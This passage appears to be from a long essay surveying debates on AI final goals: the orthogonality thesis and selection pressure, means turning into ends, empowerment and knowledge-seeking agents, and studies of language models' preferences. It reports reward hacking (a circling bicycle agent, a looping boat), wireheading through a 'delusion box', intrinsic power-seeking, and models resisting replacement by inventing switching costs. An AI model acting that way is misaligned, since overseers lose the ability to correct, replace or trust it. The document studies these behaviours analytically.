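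A commenter on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* doubts that the most intelligent agents would win. Ants are very successful because they suit their environments well, even though evolution improves them very slowly. Small programs could copy themselves using almost no resources, and could take useful mechanisms from their competitors much more reliably than DNA allows. Huge numbers of simple, varied and quickly changing programs might then outcompete a few highly intelligent ones.

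lumpenspace answers that ants are not competing with humans to rule the universe, and that if they were, humans could change their environment faster than they could adapt. Humans could certainly destroy an anthill. But people have been trying for a very long time to rid their houses of ants and cockroaches, and they still have both. The reply also does not deal with the part of the objection about programs, which could adapt much faster than ants.

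Another critic argues more generally that because thinking uses energy, selection removes whatever intelligence is not needed, which may be why evolution took so long to produce humans. So far, more intelligence has sometimes opened up new sources of energy, which creates the impression of a steady trend toward more intelligence. But if physics allows only so many discoveries, extra intelligence may eventually bring no advantage, and the most competitive thing could be a probe just clever enough to copy itself.

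One defender of the selection argument responds that intelligence gains more resources than it uses, and that the species on Earth that thinks the most has also taken the most energy. The energy claim is true among animals, but plants still capture several times as much energy as humans use. Taylor gives a better reply. She expects competition to produce many kinds of agents with different levels of intelligence, as it has on Earth, and thinks that a civilisation with more probes but a bad strategy would lose a war in space. That seems right as long as enemies can surprise each other. But her view also implies that simple agents would survive alongside clever ones, so intelligence would not be the only goal left.

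### Goals that engineers select

Some critics think the selection argument is aimed at the claim that every goal is equally likely to emerge from a competition, which is not part of the orthogonality thesis. Even the strong form of the thesis is only about how hard it is to design a mind with a given goal. One critic calls the claim about competition trivially false and cannot think of anyone who holds it.

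Taylor replies that people often use the thesis as if it settled what AI systems will want. For example, when someone suggests that an advanced AI system would develop a complex and interesting goal, someone else answers "orthogonality thesis" as though that refuted it. In an informal poll run by one participant, 14 out of 16 people thought the thesis implied no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and final goals. lumpenspace has a good case against this use of the thesis, but his argument does not affect the thesis's claim about minds that someone designs on purpose.

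Deliberate design matters because people decide which AI systems to build and keep. A dachshund would lose to a wolf in a forest, but dogs far outnumber wolves because people feed dogs and choose which ones to breed. Similarly, the Darwin Gödel Machine was designed to breed coding agents for high test scores. A company that sells paperclips would keep the system that made the most paperclips, so intelligence would help a system survive only to the extent that it helped the company.

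lumpenspace might answer that engineers cannot yet give a system exactly the goal they choose. He stresses that real neural networks are messy and do not protect a neat utility function from drift. Current training methods support him on this, as the system that collected useless keys shows. But a messy system could drift in many directions, and the engineers would still be deciding which of the results to keep.

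He also accepts that systems can be dangerous long before this selection has taken effect. A crude optimiser with access to automated laboratories, hacking tools and money could cause enormous damage without reflecting on its goal, and he thinks most of the danger in the near future is of this kind. One commenter adds that an AI system might be excellent at making paperclips and bad at training its helpers, but think it was good at both. Better systems might eventually defeat it, but it could harm people before then.

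### An agent without rivals

Selection requires competitors. If a paperclip maximizer gained control of everything within reach before anyone could challenge it, no rival would be left to exploit its narrow goal. lumpenspace regards this as his opponents' strongest argument. He answers that such a singleton would still need a great deal of intelligence to watch for new threats, repair itself, manage a solar system and control its own descendants.

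Land's opponents can accept all of this and still deny that intelligence becomes a final goal. A night watchman may have to stay alert for forty years, but he doesn't have to come to love alertness for its own sake. A singleton that wanted paperclips would have the same instrumental reasons to be intelligent as it had before it became a singleton, or perhaps fewer, since it would no longer have to outwit anyone as clever as itself.

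In the discussion, a commenter suggests that becoming a singleton may not be very hard, because the largest organisations on Earth have controlled a growing share of its resources over time. lumpenspace replies that Rome, the Aztec Empire and the British Empire each dominated its own world, but none escaped competition. The British Empire helped bring about the Industrial Revolution, then stagnated and dissolved, and its parts kept competing. He expects a ruler of many galaxies either to keep becoming more intelligent or to break up in the same way.

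The British Empire consisted of millions of people with different aims from the start, and it always had foreign rivals. An agent made up of copies with the same final goal would have neither problem, at least at first. Another critic of Land compares such an agent to a body with an immune system that beats every infection, which is possible in principle even if no animal has one.

Taylor describes how competition could continue inside a single mind. Suppose one simple component scores every possible future while the mind's other components become more intelligent. Those components might develop their own drives and learn to work around the scoring component. The mind would then stop pursuing its original goal, even without a rival. But Taylor also finds it hard to rule out an agent that keeps its facts and values separate, thinks as much as it needs to, and waits until near the end of the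 universe to make paperclips.

Whether a singleton could prevent this kind of rebellion may depend on its goal. An engineer who commented on a draft of lumpenspace's post thinks that some goals could never remain stable, because they contain contradictions that nobody notices until the agent tries to achieve them. She expects that others are simple enough to be written in a programming language that can check proofs about its own programs, and then built permanently into a chip. The remaining obstacles would be time, money and enemies who attack before the work is finished. If even a few narrow goals can last this way, intelligence is not the only goal that can.

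### Findings that would count against the argument

lumpenspace names five findings that would make him change his mind or take less comfort from his view. One is that increasingly capable models perfectly preserve the literal targets of their training through major changes in ontology. Another is that systems which modify themselves protect whatever goals they inherited, without drifting towards keeping more options open.

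Both findings would be evidence against Land, but failing to find them would do little to support him. A system that set out to open chests and ended up collecting keys has failed to preserve its goal, but it has not moved closer to wanting intelligence for its own sake. To support the selection argument, researchers would have to find that many systems with different starting goals drift in the same direction, and that they still pursue intelligence when it no longer helps them with anything else.

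lumpenspace would also give up the argument if agents that optimise for intelligence routinely lost to agents with rigid, narrow targets in complex environments. This is the most promising of his tests because someone could set up the competition. For example, researchers could give two groups of agents the same computing power in a simulated world, reward one group for gathering resources and the other for improving its own predictions, and see which group took over. The result would depend heavily on how much there was to learn in that world, as it does in the table above. One commenter who found the argument convincing had trouble making it concrete enough to bet on.

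If reflection did not tend to weaken narrow, local goals in humans or AI systems, he would count that as strong evidence against his view. The evidence from humans is mixed. The philosopher Peter Singer reflected on ordinary morality and rejected much of it, but he arrived at concern for the welfare of all sentient beings rather than at maximizing intelligence. lumpenspace points to rockets and particle accelerators as signs that an ape's desire for status and exploration can grow into something much grander. He also mentions people who ruin their lives over chess, a narrow goal that some extremely intelligent people hold.

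The last finding would be that a singleton manages to lock in a narrow goal before selection can act on it. lumpenspace says this would make his view much less comforting, even if he is right about the very long run.

### Whether the winners would be worth having

Land and lumpenspace both welcome the prospect of intelligence pursuing its own growth. In the discussion of the post, lumpenspace says a universe full of paperclips would have no value. He thinks a universe organised around growing intelligence would contain the only process we know of that can create new value.

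Yudkowsky and others worry that human values are fragile, so a future shaped by anything else would contain almost nothing worth caring about. This is the objection lumpenspace takes most seriously. He concedes that value is very fragile if it means the exact continuation of present-day human morality, but he sees no reason why only human brains could produce value in the sense of richer thought, understanding and beauty.

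That may well be true, but it does not follow from the selection argument. Competition might favour agents that are good at acquiring energy and have no interest in beauty. lumpenspace would have to show that growing intelligence brings these other things with it, or that it is valuable without them.

When another participant asked what he meant by "value", he answered that a valuable universe contains things that the most intelligent agent available finds interesting. If a paperclip maximizer were the most intelligent agent left, a universe full of paperclips might count as valuable under this definition.

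## How knowledge and power can become ends in themselves

Some final values clearly began as means to other ends. People often start out wanting money, knowledge or power for some other purpose and end up wanting it for itself. Something similar can happen to an AI system in training, and researchers have also described agents that pursue only power or knowledge. Nick Land's stronger claim, that every final value began as an exaggerated means, is hard to establish.

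### Misers, sailors and rats

In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill wrote that money is no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, apart from what it will buy. Yet he observed that people often want to have money more than they want to spend it, and that this desire can keep growing while they lose interest in the things it buys. He thought much the same was true of power and fame, although these also bring some immediate pleasure.

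Mill also believed that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end, so he had to explain how a miser could want money for itself. He answered that money had become part of the miser's happiness. In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore called this a "naked and glaring" contradiction, since by happiness Mill meant pleasure, and money is not a pleasure. Moore's objection is a problem for Mill's theory of happiness, but Mill could still be right that misers come to want money for itself.

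Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that human motives in general grow out of earlier ones and then continue without them, which he called functional autonomy. A sailor who went to sea to earn a living may become a wealthy banker and still long for the sea. A student may choose a subject because the class meets at a convenient hour and find it absorbing for the rest of their life. Allport also describes a businessman who has long had enough money but ruins his health, and sometimes his finances, to carry on with his plans.

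Allport also cites experiments on rats. Some rats that had learned a habit when hungry continued it when they were full. Others kept using a long, difficult path for a while after learning a short, easy one. In another experiment, a researcher twice put collodion, a liquid that dries into a film, on rats' ears to make the rats scratch. A month after the experiment began, the ears showed no irritation under a microscope, but the rats were still cleaning them much more than other rats did.

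The rats' behavior is weaker evidence than the sailor's, because an animal can repeat a movement out of habit without wanting anything. The sailor will look for another ship if his usual one stops running, which is harder to explain as habit.

The psychologist William McDougall had objected to theories like Allport's on the grounds that if practice turns means into ends, the skills people practise most should become their strongest motives, but hardly anyone gets dressed for the sake of getting dressed. Allport answered that a skill drives people only while they are still learning it. A new driver is eager to master the car, then uses it to get to work. The interests that last are the ones people can never finish, such as art, science and love.

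If Allport is right, knowledge and power are especially likely to become ends in themselves, because there is always more of them to get. But his explanation relies on the tension humans feel about unfinished tasks, which an AI system may not feel.

### Why evolution rewards the means

Evolution has also turned means into ends, but over many generations. Curiosity and social status are among the examples that JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek give.

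Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment* why evolution would work this way. An animal that touches a fire feels pain and moves away, without estimating how the burn will affect its chances of survival. Most animals could not do that calculation, so they evolved to seek and avoid simpler things. Even humans rarely do it. Most people would say it is better to own a corkscrew than not, without comparing the lives they might lead with and without one.

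Suppose an animal comes across 100 patches of unfamiliar ground. Exploring a patch takes 1 unit of energy, and 90 of the patches contain food that provides 5 units. A curious animal explores all of them and gains 450 − 100 = 350 units. A calculating animal first uses 0.2 units per patch to work out which are worth exploring, then explores only the 90 with food. It gains 450 − 90 − 20 = 340 units, so the curious animal does better.

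If working it out used only 0.05 units per patch, the calculating animal would gain 355 and do better than the curious one. An agent therefore does better by wanting a means for its own sake when the means nearly always helps and checking takes a lot of effort. Greater intelligence may make checking easier, which would weaken this reason. That is a difficulty for Land, who expects the means to take over as intelligence grows.

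### Paying to keep power

It is hard to tell whether people want power for its own sake, because power usually brings other benefits. In *Who wants Power?*, Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) designed an experiment to remove those benefits and ran it with 1,800 people in six countries.

In the first part, each participant chose ten times how to divide points, which were worth money, between two strangers. One option gave each stranger 2,000 points. The second option gave one stranger 3,000 points and the other an amount that changed from round to round. The participant earned the same either way. The researchers used these choices to estimate which unequal division the participant found as good as the equal one.

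In the second part, the participant saw the same two divisions again, with two new strangers, and could either choose one or let someone else choose. The researchers measured how much the participant would pay to make the choice. Since the participant liked both divisions equally and chose in private, any payment was only for the chance to decide.

Of the 1,514 people for whom the researchers could find a point of indifference, 41.4% would pay to decide, 39.8% would pay nothing either way, and 18.8% would pay to avoid deciding. Those who wanted to decide would give up 8.2% of their endowment on average, and those who wanted to avoid it would give up 4.7%. In *Preferences for Power*, Pikulina and Tergiman also found that a substantial fraction of people accept lower pay in exchange for power over others.

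These results are good evidence that many people value power for itself, at least a little. But the power was only over the earnings of two strangers, which is much narrower than the ability to bring about many different outcomes. Some participants may also have slightly preferred one of the divisions, since the researchers could only estimate where they were indifferent. Most of the 1,514 participants would not pay anything to decide, so wanting power for itself is far from universal even among humans.

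Gomez-Martinez and Herz quote Bertrand Russell's comparison of two politicians. One wants to see certain laws passed and seeks power to pass them. The other wants personal success and adopts whatever programme is most likely to bring it. An agent whose final goal is power would be like the second politician, with no laws it wanted to pass.

### Rewarding a useful step

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns to behave in ways that earn it reward. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, the system may take a long time to succeed even once, so designers often reward progress too. This speeds up learning, but it can also teach the system to make progress without finishing the task.

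*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes several agents that pursued a means instead of the end it was meant to serve. In an example from 1998, researchers trained an agent to steer a bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for getting closer. It learned to circle the goal, earning reward on every approach. In another example, a boat in a racing game earned reward for hitting targets along the course. It circled, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never completed the lap.

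Designers can avoid this mistake if they notice it. For example, they could penalise the bicycle agent for moving away from the goal as much as they reward it for moving closer, so that a full circle earns no net reward. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues worked out a general way to reward progress without changing which behaviour is best.

The mistake is harder to avoid when a system learns what to reward from people's choices. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She might enjoy vegetables more, or she might hate them and eat them for her health. In the first case, a good assistant would cook vegetables more often. In the second, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

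A common method of learning from choices assumes that people pick whatever is more rewarding now, but they also consider what will happen later. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method then treats the whole value of a situation, including everything a person expects to follow from it, as immediate reward. For example, it would count all the years of good health that Alice expects from vegetables as part of the immediate reward of eating them.

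Marklund and colleagues describe a world with three states to show how much harm this can do. An agent waits in a common state, where it gets no reward. After a while it reaches a useful state, where it loses 1 unit of reward. It can stay there, losing another unit each time, or move on to the goal, where it receives M units. From the goal it returns to the common state and has to wait again.

Now suppose the agent has learned the right rewards except for one error: it gives the useful step a reward of M/20 instead of −1. If M is 100, the step seems to be worth 5. The agent's average rewards per move are then:

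| Average wait in the common state | True reward from going to the goal | Learned reward from going to the goal | Learned reward from staying on the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 moves | 9.9 | 10.5 | 5 |
| 18 moves | 4.95 | 5.25 | 5 |
| 98 moves | 0.99 | 1.05 | 5 |

With a wait of 8 or 18 moves, the error does no harm, because the agent still does best by going to the goal. With a wait of 98 moves, the agent gets the most learned reward by staying on the step forever, but its true average reward is then −1, the worst possible in this world. If the average wait is w moves, the agent gets stuck when the learned reward for the step is more than M/(w + 1). For a wait of 98 moves, a learned reward of just over 1 is enough, even though the goal is worth 100.

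Treating a means as an end is most dangerous when the goal is hard to reach again and the means is easy to repeat. In an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, an agent trained on learned rewards stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Completing the level ended the game, so the agent could reach the goal only once, but there was no limit on how long it could stand at the top of the ladder.

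An AI trained on people's choices might learn to value money, knowledge or computing power for its own sake, even if those people wanted it only for what they could do with it. Suppose a company trains an assistant on its managers' choices, and the managers usually prefer to end the month with more money in the budget because they expect to spend it later. The assistant might learn that unspent money is good in itself and find reasons never to spend it.

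Marklund and colleagues also suggest that an agent could come to treat self-preservation as an end. They imagine someone who wants an agent to shut down. The agent learns to value steps towards shutting down, so it stays on to keep taking them. But this agent wants the steps for their own sake, and survival is still only a means to taking more of them.

### Turner's intrinsic power-seeking

Alexander Turner, whose theorems concern power as a means, thinks AI systems might also come to want power for its own sake. Writing online as TurnTrout, he argues that this could happen even if no one rewards power by mistake. People will train AI systems to complete tasks reliably on their own, and many tasks involve gaining some kind of power, such as money or access to computers. Training will repeatedly reinforce whatever parts of a system led it to seek power. Turner thinks there is a "decent chance"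 that those parts will end up favouring power for the system's own sake, not just for the user's benefit.

The writer gwern replied that he could not see how this differs from ordinary instrumental power-seeking. He argued that an agent facing unpredictable tasks should keep some savings and buy some extra computing power, just as people buy insurance without knowing what will go wrong. Any agent also has to stop deliberating eventually and act. In a sense, muscles "intrinsically desire" to contract when signaled, but they still serve the person's purposes.

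In the discussion of *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, another participant passed on Turner's answer that he meant the system as a whole would seek power without this being part of any larger plan. He was not claiming that small parts of the system have desires of their own.

The two kinds of agent would behave differently once power stopped being useful. The prudent agent gwern describes would stop buying computing power if it were certain it would never need more, while Turner's agent would keep buying it. Another commenter suggests a third possibility, in which the system seeks too much power because doing so has usually worked. This would be a bias in how it pursues its other goals, closer to the rats' scratching than to the sailor's love of the sea.

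If gaining power always helped in training, all three agents would have earned the same rewards, and training could not have favoured one over another. This may also be why the AI system in Salib's example kept collecting keys it could not use. Designers could make Turner's outcome less likely by including many tasks in which extra power is useless or harmful. Turner's argument gives a good reason to worry that a system might come to want power for its own sake, but it does not show that most systems would.

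### Agents that keep their options open

Some researchers have deliberately made power the objective. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv noted that chimpanzees seek status, people seek money, and good Othello players try to have as many moves available as possible. They proposed a measure of what these have in common, called empowerment, and summed up the principle behind it as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

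Empowerment is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later observations. Channel capacity comes from the theory of communication, where it measures how much information a sender can reliably get through to a receiver. Here the agent is sending information to its own future senses:

E = max I(A; S)

A is the agent's next n actions and S is what it observes afterwards. I is their mutual information, the number of bits of information the actions provide about the observation. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so E depends on what the agent could do rather than what it will do. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as a measure of possibility rather than reward.

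An agent with a hundred buttons that all have the same effect has 0 bits of empowerment. An agent that can reliably bring about either of two results, and can tell them apart, has 1 bit. If it gets the wrong result 10% of the time, it has about 0.53 bits.

When actions have certain results, empowerment is just the logarithm, to base 2, of the number of different observations that the agent can bring about. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of an agent on an endless grid that can see where it is. At each step it can stay put or move one cell up, down, left or right. There are 4 cells exactly one step away, 8 cells two steps away, and 4k cells k steps away, so the number of cells it can reach within n steps is

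1 + 4(1 + 2 + … + n) = 2n² + 2n + 1

Its empowerment is therefore log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits for one step, log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits for two and log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits for five.

Putting an immovable box on the grid blocks some paths and can lower a nearby agent's five-step empowerment to 5.86 bits, or 58 reachable cells. If the agent can push the box, its empowerment near the box can instead rise to 7.79 bits, because it can bring about about 221 different combinations of its own position and the box's. Being able to push the box doesn't increase empowerment if the agent can't see where the box is.

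An agent that maximises empowerment behaves very differently from one that wants power as a means. In the earlier example of a room with three doors, an agent that wanted outcome C went through the door to C. An agent that can either stay in the room or go through one of the doors has four possible results and an empowerment of 2 bits. Behind any door it would have 0 bits, so an empowerment maximiser would stay in the room forever. Such an agent might collect resources, but it would have little reason to use them up. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that it will not seek out a goal that leaves it with few options.

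An agent that sought empowerment for its own sake would have reason to stay alive, since a dead agent has no influence on anything, and to improve itself. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), point out that an agent can gain empowerment by changing its own senses and its means of acting. An agent that lived in total darkness would lose its eyes if keeping them used any resources. But if it could produce flashes of light, it would keep both its eyes and that ability, even if they had no other use.

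Klyubin and colleagues suggested that seeking empowerment helps animals survive, because an animal can't learn from mistakes that kill it. Salge and colleagues say the evidence for this idea is not yet conclusive. Whether or not it is true of animals, someone who builds an agent to maximise empowerment has turned a possible means of survival into a final goal.

Power, like intelligence, is not a single goal. An agent that plans two steps ahead may prefer a different position from one that plans fifty steps ahead. The empowerment measure in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a setting for which parts of the future an agent seeks to control. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies empowerment to a human who shares an environment with a robot. A designer could therefore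 make a robot that cares only about the human's power, not its own.

### Agents that seek knowledge

An empowerment maximiser with plenty of options may be content to know very little about the rest of the world. Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, wants only to learn. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), define it as an idealised agent that considers every computer program that might be generating its observations. It gives each program a prior probability and rules out the ones that do not fit what it has seen. If h is the agent's history so far and ρ(h) is the total prior probability of the programs that still fit, its utility is

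u(h) = −ρ(h)

The agent tries to maximize its utility at some fixed distance in the future, which means ruling out programs with as much total probability as it can. Suppose eight programs are equally likely. The agent would choose an experiment that leaves only one of them possible, for a utility of −1/8, over one that leaves four, for a utility of −1/2.

In this model, a screen of random static is an excellent source of knowledge because every new dot rules out more programs. A curious agent might therefore keep watching static that would bore a physicist.

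Ring and Orseau wanted to know what different agents would do if they could falsify their own observations. They imagined a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and the world and changes what the agent observes in whatever way it chooses. They compared four agents:

| What the agent wants | What it does with the box |
|---|---|
| Reward | Sets its reward signal to the maximum |
| To reach a goal, judged by its observations | Shows itself observations in which it has reached the goal |
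| To predict its next observation correctly | Shows itself something easy to predict |
| Knowledge | Does not keep using the box |

The reward-seeking agent may try to use the box even if it isn't certain that the box exists. Suppose it expects a reward of 0.5 per step without the box, out of a maximum of 1, and believes with probability P that the box exists. Trying to use the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most 0.5P + (1 − P), even if the agent would get the maximum reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore try to use the box if P is above 2/3, and possibly at lower values of P.

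The knowledge-seeking agent has no such temptation, because it cannot learn anything about the world outside the box from observations it has made up itself. This is an advantage of knowledge as a final goal. An agent that maximised empowerment, which Ring and Orseau did not consider, would probably want to keep the box. Empowerment counts only the influence that an agent can observe, and with the box the agent could make itself observe anything.

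Goals other than knowledge can also have this advantage. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard recommends defining an agent's goal in terms of its model of the world instead of its raw observations. A paperclip maximizer built this way would know that the delusion box only produces pictures of paperclips. Hibbard concedes that the agent needs an accurate model, but he points out that an agent without one has simpler problems, such as harming itself by mistaking a dangerous object for a harmless one.

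Ring and Orseau show how a reward-seeking agent could start to behave as if it wanted only to survive. They chose each agent's goal and do not show a reward-seeker becoming a knowledge-seeker. In the second half of their paper, the world can also rewrite an agent's code. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box already gets the maximum reward at every step, so it can lose reward only if something changes its code and stops it from using the box. In a simplified case, Ring and Orseau argue that its best behaviour is identical to that of an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact.

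Survival is still only a means for the reward-seeker. If someone offered to replace its code with a program that was certain to collect the maximum reward forever, it would not object, but the agent that wanted to keep its code intact would refuse.

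## Telling an agent's final goal from what it does

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker protects its code in the same way as an agent that wants only to keep its code intact, so an observer could not tell them apart. The same problem arises with all the convergent drives, since an agent that follows them could have nearly any final goal.

### Different goals, the same behaviour

One alignment researcher argues that an agent's final goal may hardly show in its behaviour, even if the agent makes no effort to hide it. In the researcher's example, someone who watches a farmer sow seed, pull up weeds and fence out animals soon becomes confident that the farmer wants to grow crops, but can't tell whether the farmer will eat the crops or sell them, because both plans require the same work.

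Suppose three AI agents land on three uninhabited planets. One wants paperclips, one wants to be as intelligent as possible, and one wants as much control over its planet as it can get. For the first century, each of them builds solar panels, opens mines, makes computer chips and designs better versions of itself. An observer who picks one of the planets and gives each goal a probability of 1/3 can update on what happens there with Bayes' rule:

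P(goal | behaviour) = P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal) / P(behaviour)

If an agent's three possible goals are equally likely, and a new chip factory is 90% likely under each, then each goal still has a probability of 0.9 × 1/3 ÷ 0.9 = 1/3 after the factory opens. A hundred more such factories wouldn't change this. But if the agent then melts down its factories and turns them into paperclips, which had a 50% chance under the paperclip goal and a 0.1% chance under each of the others, the probability that it wants paperclips rises to 99.6%.

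Most of what an agent does may be uninformative about its final goal, even if most possible projects are informative. Suppose ten agents each pursue energy, computing power and one unique project. Only two of their twelve aims are shared, but those two make up two-thirds of each agent's aims.

A resource is also weaker evidence of its owner's plans if the owner can easily exchange it for something else. A traveller who changes a few hundred dollars into the local currency probably plans to buy small things nearby, whereas someone with a large bank balance could be planning almost anything. A medieval farmer who owned an ox probably had something to plough or pull, since he could not heat his house with it. Electricity can power a heater or a tractor. Agents have reason to make their resources more interchangeable, so resources may become weaker evidence of their owners' plans as technology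 improves.

An agent's actions still give some clues about its final goal. If it burns down a forest to make room for solar panels, it probably doesn't care much about the forest, and if it digs a mine that produces iron but nothing useful for chips, that is some evidence that it wants paperclips. But the researcher suspects that most of the work toward an ambitious goal is making the goal possible, especially by having the right ideas, and that nearly any agent would do this part in much the same way. This is plausible for an agent that wants to fill a galaxy with paperclips, but less so for one with a modest goal, since a robot that only wants a tidy kitchen will start cleaning it on the first day.

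### Tests that could separate the goals

An observer can learn more from situations in which different goals call for different actions. For example, the agent might reach a point where further growth no longer helps it, or where it has all it needs and would have to pay to keep its spare capability. Someone might also offer to replace it with an equally capable successor that shares its goal, or with a smarter one that does not. The candidates for the final goal make different predictions:

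| Final goal | When growth no longer pays | When it has spare capability | Successor with the same goal | Smarter successor without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A particular outcome, such as 1,000 paperclips | Makes the paperclips | Gives it up | Accepts | Refuses |
| Intelligence | Keeps trying to get smarter | Never regards it as spare | Accepts, unless it wants to be the intelligent one | Accepts, if the successor will keep getting smarter |
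| Power for itself | Keeps its power | Never regards it as spare | Refuses | Refuses |
| Its own survival | Builds defences | Gives up whatever does not make it safer | Refuses | Refuses |
| Copies of its pattern | Makes copies | Turns it into copies | Accepts, if the successor carries the pattern | Refuses |
| Shared values and concepts | Supports minds that have them | Gives up whatever does not help such minds | Accepts | Refuses |

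The two offers of a successor are most useful together. An agent that accepts the faithful successor and refuses the smarter one seems to care about its goal more than about itself. If it refuses both, it may want power or survival, or it may doubt that the first successor is faithful. If it accepts both, it may want intelligence, but an agent with no preference about being replaced would do the same.

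The other tests have problems too. A patient paperclip maximizer might spend a million years growing before it makes any paperclips, so not having made any yet is weak evidence that it doesn't want them. An agent that has finished its 1,000 paperclips has a reason to give up capability only if keeping it means losing something the agent cares about. Otherwise it might keep its computers and use them to recount the paperclips. Different combinations of beliefs and values can also lead to the same choices, so an observer has to know what the agent expects to happen before inferring what it wants.

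### How coherent are language models' preferences?

These tests assume that an agent has fairly stable preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in 23 language models in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred. They also swapped the order of the options, in case a model favoured whichever came first.

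They then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers. Since a model does not always give the same answer, they treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If x is 1 unit better than y on average and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the model should choose x about 92% of the time.

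The fit was better for more capable models. Among the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle like the one with tea, coffee and juice. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of sets.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some things as means to an end. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting points and two possible endings. Either starting point could lead to either ending. If a model values a good ending at 10 and a bad one at 0, it should value a starting point with a 70% chance of the good ending at 7, and one with a 20% chance at 2. Larger models' preferences fitted this pattern more closely. The pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities.

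Other results look more like the convergent drives. The models moderately favoured outcomes that gave an AI more power without coercion and outcomes in which AIs like themselves spread. Larger models tended to dislike coercive power, but they were more opposed to having their strongest preferences reversed. These results don't show whether the models want power for its own sake. A model might rate a large sum of money highly because of what it could buy, as a person would.

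Critics have questioned whether these preferences belong to the model. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) put similar choices to five models, either with no other task or while asking them to write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another also varied between contexts, typically by a factor of about 2.5.

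Rankings of outcomes involving self-preservation were among the least stable. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts. This makes it hard to say how much the model values avoiding such changes. However, three of the five models always ranked the outcomes about themselves in the same order, and only the ranking of those outcomes relative to others changed.

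A model may rank outcomes consistently without being motivated to act on that ranking, just as a judge at a dog show can rank fifty dogs consistently without wanting to take any home. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven models had consistent rankings, which correctly predicted 94.4% of new choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won a competition. In some cases the model ranked that outcome high, and in others low.

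Blind judges preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since the judges preferred their work 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged them to make an effort. The models also did worse work when success would fund something harmful, so they had not ignored the sponsor. This is good evidence that ranking an outcome highly is different from pursuing it. But the outcomes concerned religions, animals, countries and policies, so the experiment does not show whether a model would work harder to save itself from deletion.

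### Whether models value their own survival

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, gave models a simple game in which choosing the number 3 earned the most points but also led to a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or a loss of computing power. The penalty's severity ranged from 0 to 10. A model that cared about both points and survival should take the points when the threat is mild and give them up when it is severe. Of 48 combinations of model and consequence, including one in which the model could earn free time, only 5 showed this kind of coherent trade-off. The researchers found no trade-off in 26.

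They also varied whether the game was in its final round. A model that avoids shutdown only to earn more points should stop avoiding it once there are no more points to earn, while a model with survival as a final goal should still avoid it. The results did not fit a purely instrumental motive, but they do not establish that survival was a final goal, because most of the models had no consistent preference.

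*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether a model will accept a replacement. The researchers generated 1,000 scenarios in which a company could replace its AI system with one that scored slightly higher on standard tests. They put each scenario to a model twice, telling it once that it was the system in use and once that it was the proposed replacement. They counted how often it recommended keeping the old system in the first case and switching in the second, although the scores were the same both times.

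Of the 23 models, 13 did this more than 40% of the time. Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. Models defending their position often invented costs of switching, but dismissed those costs when they were the replacement.

The researchers then added different sentences to the prompt for two versions of the model Qwen3-30B, one of which reasons at length before answering:

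| What the prompt added | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor will also give its answer | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a finetuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| Put the company's interests above your own | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

Both versions resisted less when the successor was a modified version of themselves. We would expect this of an agent that cares more about its goal or its pattern than about its present body. But the evidence is weak for the reasoning version, whose baseline rate varied by about 15 percentage points between runs. The prompt also did not specify whether the successor would share the old model's goals.

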